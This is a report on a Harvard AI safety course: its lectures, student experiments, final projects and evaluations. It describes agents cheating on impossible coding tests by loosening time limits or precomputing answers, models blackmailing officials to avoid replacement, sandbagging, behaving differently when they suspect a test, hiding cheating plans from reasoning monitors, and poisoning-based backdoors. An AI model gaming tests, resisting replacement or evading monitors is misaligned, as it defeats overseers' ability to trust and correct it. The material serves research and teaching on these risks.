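Reward hacking and scheming can look alike, but only scheming requires concealment. A model asked to make a program pass a speed test is reward hacking if it loosens the time limit instead of improving the program, even if it openly reports the change. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Beth Barnes of METR gave an example of scheming in which a model might recognize a test for dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly so that its developers underestimate it.

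The guests were Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Both gave the students feedback on their experiment, which is described in *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking To Failure* (2025). The students took the idea from Anthropic research in which models blackmailed fictional officials to avoid being replaced. The students wanted to see whether agents would cheat on a simple programming task when they could not succeed honestly.

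Each agent had to write a Python program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. The students used four limits, two of them too short for any honest solution. They also varied the threat (replacement by another AI, restricted autonomy, or none) and whether the instructions prohibited changes to the tests. This made 24 combinations, and each of four models attempted each combination once. In the first round, models cheated only when the task was impossible, which was the case in 12 of each model's 24 runs.

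Some of the first instructions encouraged agents to "be creative and strategic". For a second round, the students removed these hints and the dramatic language, and added a stricter prohibition that covered every kind of cheating they had seen. The second round increased the number of runs per model from 24 to 36.

| Model | Runs with cheating, first round | Share of these in which the model acknowledged cheating | Runs with cheating, second round |
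|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 80% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 58% | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 0% | 5 |

Claude's drop from 10 to 1 suggests that the wording of the first instructions caused much of its cheating. GPT-5 mini cheated in every impossible run of the first round, regardless of the threat. The students suspected that its training had rewarded passing tests too strongly, which is the policy gradient problem from Lecture 2.

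The prohibition is harder to interpret. In the first round it covered changes to the tests, time limits and scoring, but it did not clearly forbid an agent from working out the answers in advance. GPT-5 mini did this and reasoned that it had broken no rule. Llama only raised the time limit, which it treated as a mistake that needed fixing. Neither case is clear evidence of dishonesty. But in the second round GPT-5 mini cheated more under the strictest prohibition, which did cover its methods. *Chasing the Public Score* found the opposite: explicit prohibitions reduced cheating from 100% to 8.3%. The students ran each combination only once per model, so their result could easily be chance.

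The students also looked for signs that the models knew they were in a test. Only Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, in 8 of its 24 first-round runs, and it cheated in 5 of those. Later the students told Claude to decide whether the situation was a test or real use. It chose a test in 29 runs and never cheated in them. It chose real use in seven runs and cheated in one, by changing a time limit that it took for a mistake. In Anthropic's earlier research, Claude blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it judged the situation to be real and 6.5% of the time when it judged it to be a test. The students' result points the same way but is weak evidence, because a single case of cheating would fall among the seven real-use runs by chance 19% of the time.

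Anthropic has since repeated its simulations with newer models from six developers. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model obeys a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motives of its own. The students' experiment was about agentic misalignment, since nobody asked the agents to cheat.

### Lecture 9: economic effects (October 30)

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, was the guest for the ninth lecture. The schedule lists the lecture's subjects as productivity, inequality, the replacement of workers and policy responses.

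Barak's essay, published five days later, gives his own reasoning about economic growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. If AI automates an industry that makes up a fraction *x* of the economy, and changes nothing else, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1−*x*). Software is about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add only about 2%. Automating all cognitive work, which Barak put at 30% or more, would add about 43%. To add more, AI would have to make other industries more productive, for instance through scientific discoveries.

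The speed depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Barak assumed that time horizons double every six months, and that the share of tasks longer than a given length halves each time that length doubles. AI would then go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% of them in two years. He called this assumption extremely aggressive, because it ignores the delay before businesses adopt what AI can do. Automation over the past 80 years has been slow and steady, not exponential.

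For the experiment, Zheng, Chung and colleagues first studied how financial markets reacted to 19 AI announcements between November 2022 and June 2025. They measured how interest rates on 10-year and 30-year US government bonds changed within five trading days of each announcement, and compared this with the changes they would otherwise have expected. Around early announcements such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, rates fell by as much as 0.51 percentage points, but by 2025 the changes were statistically insignificant. The students suggested that investors were at first excited about productivity and later came to expect new models.

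That explanation is doubtful because people who expect to be richer tend to save less and borrow more, so expectations of faster growth should normally raise long-term interest rates. The students acknowledged that other events could have caused the movements. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and frightened investors often buy government bonds, which lowers rates.

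The group also tested models on 70 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. An earlier version of the write-up, *Economic Impacts of Foundation Models (Experiment)*, names the models as GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. The best, GPT-5 mini, averaged 58 points out of 100. The students concluded that these models could not yet replace people on messy tasks, meaning those with incomplete information or unclear instructions. They also reported that messier tasks took longer. But GPT-4o mini had estimated both the messiness and the times, and most of its time estimates were far too high, so this finding describes the model's ratings rather than the work itself.

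In fall 2026 Barak gave the subject to two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones.

### Lecture 10: interpretability and written reasoning (November 6)

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Four researchers spoke by video: Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and Bowen Baker and Leo Gao of OpenAI. The topics on the schedule include activations, sparse autoencoders and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

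Activations are the numbers that a model's neurons produce as it processes a text. They would be easier to read if each neuron represented one feature, such as "this text is in French". But a network can store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a layer with three neurons, which has room for three features at right angles to each other. Any more must overlap. The overlap does little harm if each feature is rarely active, because two of them will seldom be active at the same time.

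A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It turns the activations *x* into a longer list of feature values *f*, none of them negative, and then adds up a learned direction for each active feature to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on active features, whose strength is λ.

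Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The arrows add up to zero, so feature values of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activations and have the same reconstruction error. But the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favors the explanation with one active feature. A larger λ gives explanations with fewer active features but worse reconstructions. Neither term guarantees that a feature means anything to people or that the original model uses it, so researchers have to check both separately.

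Nanda has come to prefer simpler tools for some purposes. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which are small classifiers used to detect one particular thing in a model's activations. He argued for combining several methods that each give some confidence that a system is safe.

Written reasoning is easier to read than activations. Baker, Gao and their colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor catches much more reward hacking if it sees an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The students in Lecture 8 tried this too, with GPT-5 mini as the monitor. When it saw only the code, it often mistook Claude's changes to the time limit for bug fixes. When it also saw the reasoning, it caught most of the cheating but raised more false alarms, for example when Claude considered cheating but didn't do it.

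Punishing a model in training whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat can remove the plan from its reasoning without stopping the cheating. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task and gets 1 point for passing the test, but loses 1 if the monitor finds such a plan. It scores 0 if it fails honestly or if it cheats after writing down the plan, but 1 if it cheats without mentioning the plan. Baker and his colleagues found that training can have this effect, which is why researchers advise laboratories not to train against the reasoning they want to monitor. Even without such training, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, a problem that several of the course's final projects took up.

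### Lectures 11 to 13: emotional reliance, military use and possible futures (November 13 to December 4)

The schedule titles the November 13 lecture "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", but the topics listed under it are domestic and international regulation, standards and audits. Barak had probably planned a lecture on regulation, changed the subject and left the old topics in place. One student complained in Harvard's evaluation that Barak sometimes changed topics and readings less than a week before class. The title also fits a final project that tested whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions.

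In September, Barak named regulation among the policy topics, along with responsible scaling and catastrophic risks. No lecture title mentions it, so it is unclear how much the course covered it, and students may have encountered it only as part of other subjects.

The schedule for November 20 lists mass surveillance, the risk that AI could destabilize relations between armed states, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Surveillance later became a practical question for Barak when OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of War. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he argued that technical safeguards do not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it takes place on a large scale. If a safeguard had an independent 1% chance of catching each improper request, it would almost certainly catch at least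 one of a thousand such requests.

A reader objected that the department might try to jailbreak the model if the safeguards had no legal backing. A successful jailbreak could work repeatedly, so the chances of catching each request would no longer be independent. Catching a request also achieves little unless the contract gives OpenAI the right to refuse it. The reader asked whether Barak had read the whole contract.

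The last lecture, on December 4, was called "AI 2035 – Possible Futures of AI". The schedule lists student project presentations and a discussion of where AI safety research should go next. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, students brought their posters to class on December 10. The course also published a video of oral presentations, so the talks and the posters may have been on different days.

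## Assignments, projects and what students thought of the course

Barak had not decided on the assignments when he posted the syllabus on Harvard's course website. By late September he had ruled out weekly homework, which he thought was hard to set for this kind of course. He announced two projects instead in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. Students who had passed Homework Zero did a mini-project and then a final project. They could also volunteer for the weekly experiments.

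### Weekly experiments and the mini-project

The weekly experiments were ungraded and did not replace any other assignment. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, Rinberg called the format a very good idea but the part of the course that most needed structure. He thought the staff should have made their expectations clearer to volunteers. In future he would give extra credit for an experiment or let it replace the mini-project. More guidance might also have improved the experiments' designs. The students in Lecture 8, for example, ran each combination of conditions only once per model.

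For the mini-project, students chose one of five papers suggested by the staff, reproduced its result and added a small extension, such as testing whether the result held up with different prompts, another model or new data. Barak reimbursed about $50 of computing costs per group. Rinberg called the mini-project the midterm assignment, but one student remembered a deadline around Thanksgiving (November 27). A midterm date fits better with Rinberg's remark that the mini-project helped students find partners for the final project.

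Rinberg chose replications because he wanted assignments that are hard to do and easy to check. A student has to get the whole experiment working to produce a graph, which a grader can then quickly compare with the main figure of the original paper. The extension meant that students could not simply run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the original researchers' code. Rinberg thought this was a decent safeguard in 2025 but might stop working as AI tools improved.

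He also saw replication as a useful job for universities. He wrote that many AI safety papers have the flavor of "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics can find out when such results don't hold.

### The final project

The staff assigned the final project in early November. About two weeks later, each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal, which the whole class could read. Rinberg met most of the groups and limited each meeting strictly to 30 minutes. He doubted that many students read one another's proposals, but thought that writing one forced them to plan.

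That left students about two weeks, including Thanksgiving, before the paper was due on December 3. The paper had to be 5 to 10 pages long, in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Students brought a printed poster to class on December 10. Most worked in groups of two to four, and Barak offered up to about $500 for computing per project, though most groups spent much less.

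Students could choose between two kinds of project. An extended replication was a larger version of the mini-project, in which they reproduced a known result with some changes to the original method. Open-ended research suited students who wanted to continue after the course. To prepare them, the staff put more weight on careful evaluations, a good review of earlier work and a "theory of change", an explanation of how the research could make AI safer.

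Rinberg collected ideas from other researchers, such as a test of how well AI can carry out scams. About five groups used his list. He noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics from the lectures, especially persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

Rinberg linked to a grading rubric for each project, but neither *Reflections* nor Barak's course website shows how much each project counted toward the final grade. One student asked for a breakdown of grades in the syllabus. Another wrote in Harvard's evaluation, "I have no idea what the grading for the course is".

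### What the projects found

Students completed about 23 projects, and Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) has abstracts of 19. The topics range from the geometry of a model's activations to legal complaints drafted by chatbots, which invented 5% to more than 30% of the case law. At least two projects became papers outside the course, one in December 2025 on introspection and one in February 2026 on written reasoning.

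**Backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, and an attacker can plant one by poisoning a model's training data. One group borrowed a measure from pharmacology, the dose at which half the subjects respond. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 poisoning rates, about 11 copies per rate. The backdoor reached 50% activation at a poisoning rate of 3.60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.33% to 3.82%. Near this threshold, identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others, so finding no backdoor in one model does not show that its training data is safe.

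The percentage may not carry over to other datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In pretraining, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. If fine-tuning works the same way, the students' threshold would fall to 0.36% in a dataset ten times as large.

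Two groups worked on fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from its answers alone, as Rinberg had suggested. One group collected responses from seven major models to 4,410 prompts and turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A classifier trained on these embeddings named the right model 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It also worked on versions of the models it had not seen in training.

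The other group, Lim, Moore, Pepe and Shephard, worried that a developer could train a model to evade any fixed set of questions, so they used a program that evolves new ones. Their method distinguished GPT-4.1 from a small Llama model at least 90% of the time. This was an easier task because it involved only two models, of very different sizes, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

**Introspection.** Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, tested whether a model can detect changes to its own activations. They repeated an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who spoke in Lecture 10, on the same kind of Llama model as the backdoor group. To find the direction for a concept such as "satellites", they took the model's activations for that word and subtracted the average activations for a set of other words. They scaled the result to length 1,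 giving a vector *v*, and added it to the activations *h* at one layer while the model was working:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The students then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the best combination of layer, strength and type of vector, it named the concept 20% of the time, the same rate Anthropic had reported for Claude. The average over all combinations was 3.3%. Performance also fell when the students changed the question and asked only whether they had injected a given concept. The best result was then 60%, against 50% for guessing.

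Hahami and colleagues were more impressed that the model could classify the strength of an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. Its accuracy reached 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the 70% comes from a setting in which α was always 9, so the right answer was always "moderate", and a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. Over all settings the model scored 18.3%, which is below chance, although incoherent replies also counted as failures. The result is weak evidence that the model could sense the strength.

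In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to tell when a model's written reasoning is useless to a monitor. A model may choose its answer first and justify it afterwards, hide information in a code, or work out the answer internally while writing something irrelevant. Most of the coauthors were outside Harvard, so the paper is not a good measure of what students could do in a month.

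Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and *q* the probability after the researchers have removed that reasoning. The score is

(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the score is 0.91, so the model needed its reasoning. If *q* is also 0.9, the score is 0, and the model may have written the reasoning only as a justification. To detect a code, the researchers reword the reasoning instead of removing it, since this preserves the meaning but breaks the code. To detect hidden computation, they replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task.

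They tested the scores on models they had trained to have each fault. For instance, they put the answer in the question and trained a model to write out the reasoning anyway. The scores distinguished the faults, but the signs appeared at different stages of training, so a single check could miss them. They used tasks that a model could rarely solve without reasoning, because on an easy question a score near 0 might mean only that the model did not need to reason.

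### How students rated the course

Of the 65 students enrolled, 44 responded to Harvard's evaluation, but no question received more than 35 answers. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Readings and other materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
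| Barak as instructor, overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Barak's enthusiasm for the subject | 28 | 4.75 | 4.51 |
| Barak's availability outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |

Students reported working an average of 5.5 hours a week outside class. Ten of 32 found the course easy or very easy, and five found it difficult. Eighteen of 32 said it had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". These answers don't show how their plans changed, but several students wrote that they now wanted to work in AI safety.

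The comparison with the department is probably biased in the course's favor, because the staff had selected students partly for their interest in the subject, while ordinary courses have to take many who are less interested. Almost half the class also left the overall question blank.

### Complaints and the staff's answers

Many complaints were about late instructions. One student wrote that the staff sometimes changed requirements or deadlines with less than a week to go, and another had not budgeted time for a second team project. Rinberg agreed that the final project should start earlier and that students should see the rubrics sooner. He said that the staff were teaching the course for the first time and that graduate-level students could reasonably infer what was expected. But at least one group did not know how closely its mini-project had to match the original results and had to ask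 the staff shortly before the deadline.

Students disagreed about feedback. One wrote "Barely any feedback", while another appreciated the detailed comments on projects. This may partly reflect how unevenly the staff shared the work. One student said a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments while Barak and the others were "rather tuned-out", and another praised only Rinberg among the fellows. Rinberg gave Barak much more credit, but he wrote that the course had taken a great deal of his time and that repeating it would require staff willing to put in as much.

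Several students wanted more technical depth, such as problem sets or more time on the training methods in Lecture 2. Barak had worried in September that students would learn less without enough hands-on work, but he was not sure he wanted to give up the course's breadth. Rinberg thought the number of assignments was right. The students who asked for more mini-projects had a good case, since the class liked the projects and many had time to spare.

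The staff used Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for submissions and a separate website for the syllabus. One student noted that nothing was on Canvas, Harvard's usual platform, and asked for everything in one place. Rinberg mentioned this complaint in his summary of student opinion but not in his recommendations.

The angriest comment was about the recordings. A student objected, partly in capital letters, that putting almost every session on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Rinberg reported that only a small percentage of the class felt this way. In Harvard's evaluation, 27 of 29 students said they were comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, though this does not show that they had the chance to argue. The student who objected to the recordings also wanted more time for debate and a room in which everyone could see one another. Barak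 let outside speakers opt out of recording, but announced no similar choice for students.

### Barak's position at OpenAI

Barak works on OpenAI's alignment team, so he was teaching students to judge methods that he and his colleagues develop. He disclosed this on the course website as a potential conflict of interest. He promised to discuss models from several companies and invited students with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He also wrote that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

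In September Barak admitted that the problem was hard to avoid, since he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew its methods best, including deliberative alignment and the Model Spec. When a reader suggested inviting more people he didn't know, he listed seven confirmed speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He also said he did not want a series of "canned talks" unconnected to what students had already seen.

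Of the ten outside speakers on the schedule, four worked for OpenAI and four for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI employees were the only guests for the lectures on content policies and economic effects, subjects in which the company has a commercial interest.

One student said the course's main problem was that it "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". More speakers from Anthropic would not solve this, because they also work in the industry. The student wanted the class to question the guests' research much more. The readings were more varied than the speakers, and included Narayanan and Kapoor's case against expecting rapid change. Other students valued the course because it showed them how people at AI companies think.

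Readers of Rinberg's post raised a different concern. One quoted OpenAI's alignment blog, leaving out several words, as saying that the company wants to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The reader considered this extremely dangerous and feared that such courses would dismiss the danger and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. Barak devoted a lecture to recursive self-improvement, but the students' notes mostly cover how fast it could go rather than the reader's objection that companies should perhaps not attempt it.

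Another commenter thought it acceptable for a teacher to work for OpenAI if he made clear that many reasonable people consider AI companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The commenter somewhat trusted Barak to do this, and worried more that people with the strongest concerns about AI rarely get to teach such courses, because computer science departments seldom hire them.

### Later versions of the course

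When Barak taught the course again in fall 2026, two academics spoke in place of OpenAI's chief economist, which partly addresses the complaint about industry speakers.

*Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Academy in Toronto, lists Barak's lecture notes among those from similar courses. Its syllabus is more theoretical than his and includes the mathematics of agency, which is close to agent foundations, a subject Barak had declined to teach.

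Rinberg believed that other universities could run a similar course without famous speakers. This is hard to judge from the evaluation, because students praised the speakers most often. Computing costs should be manageable, since the total would have been about $11,500 even if all of the roughly 23 final projects had used their full allowance. In a comment under Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at "cG", presumably the funder Coefficient Giving, invited faculty and graduate students at research universities to apply if they wanted to run their own version, and said the organization might help with administrative costs.
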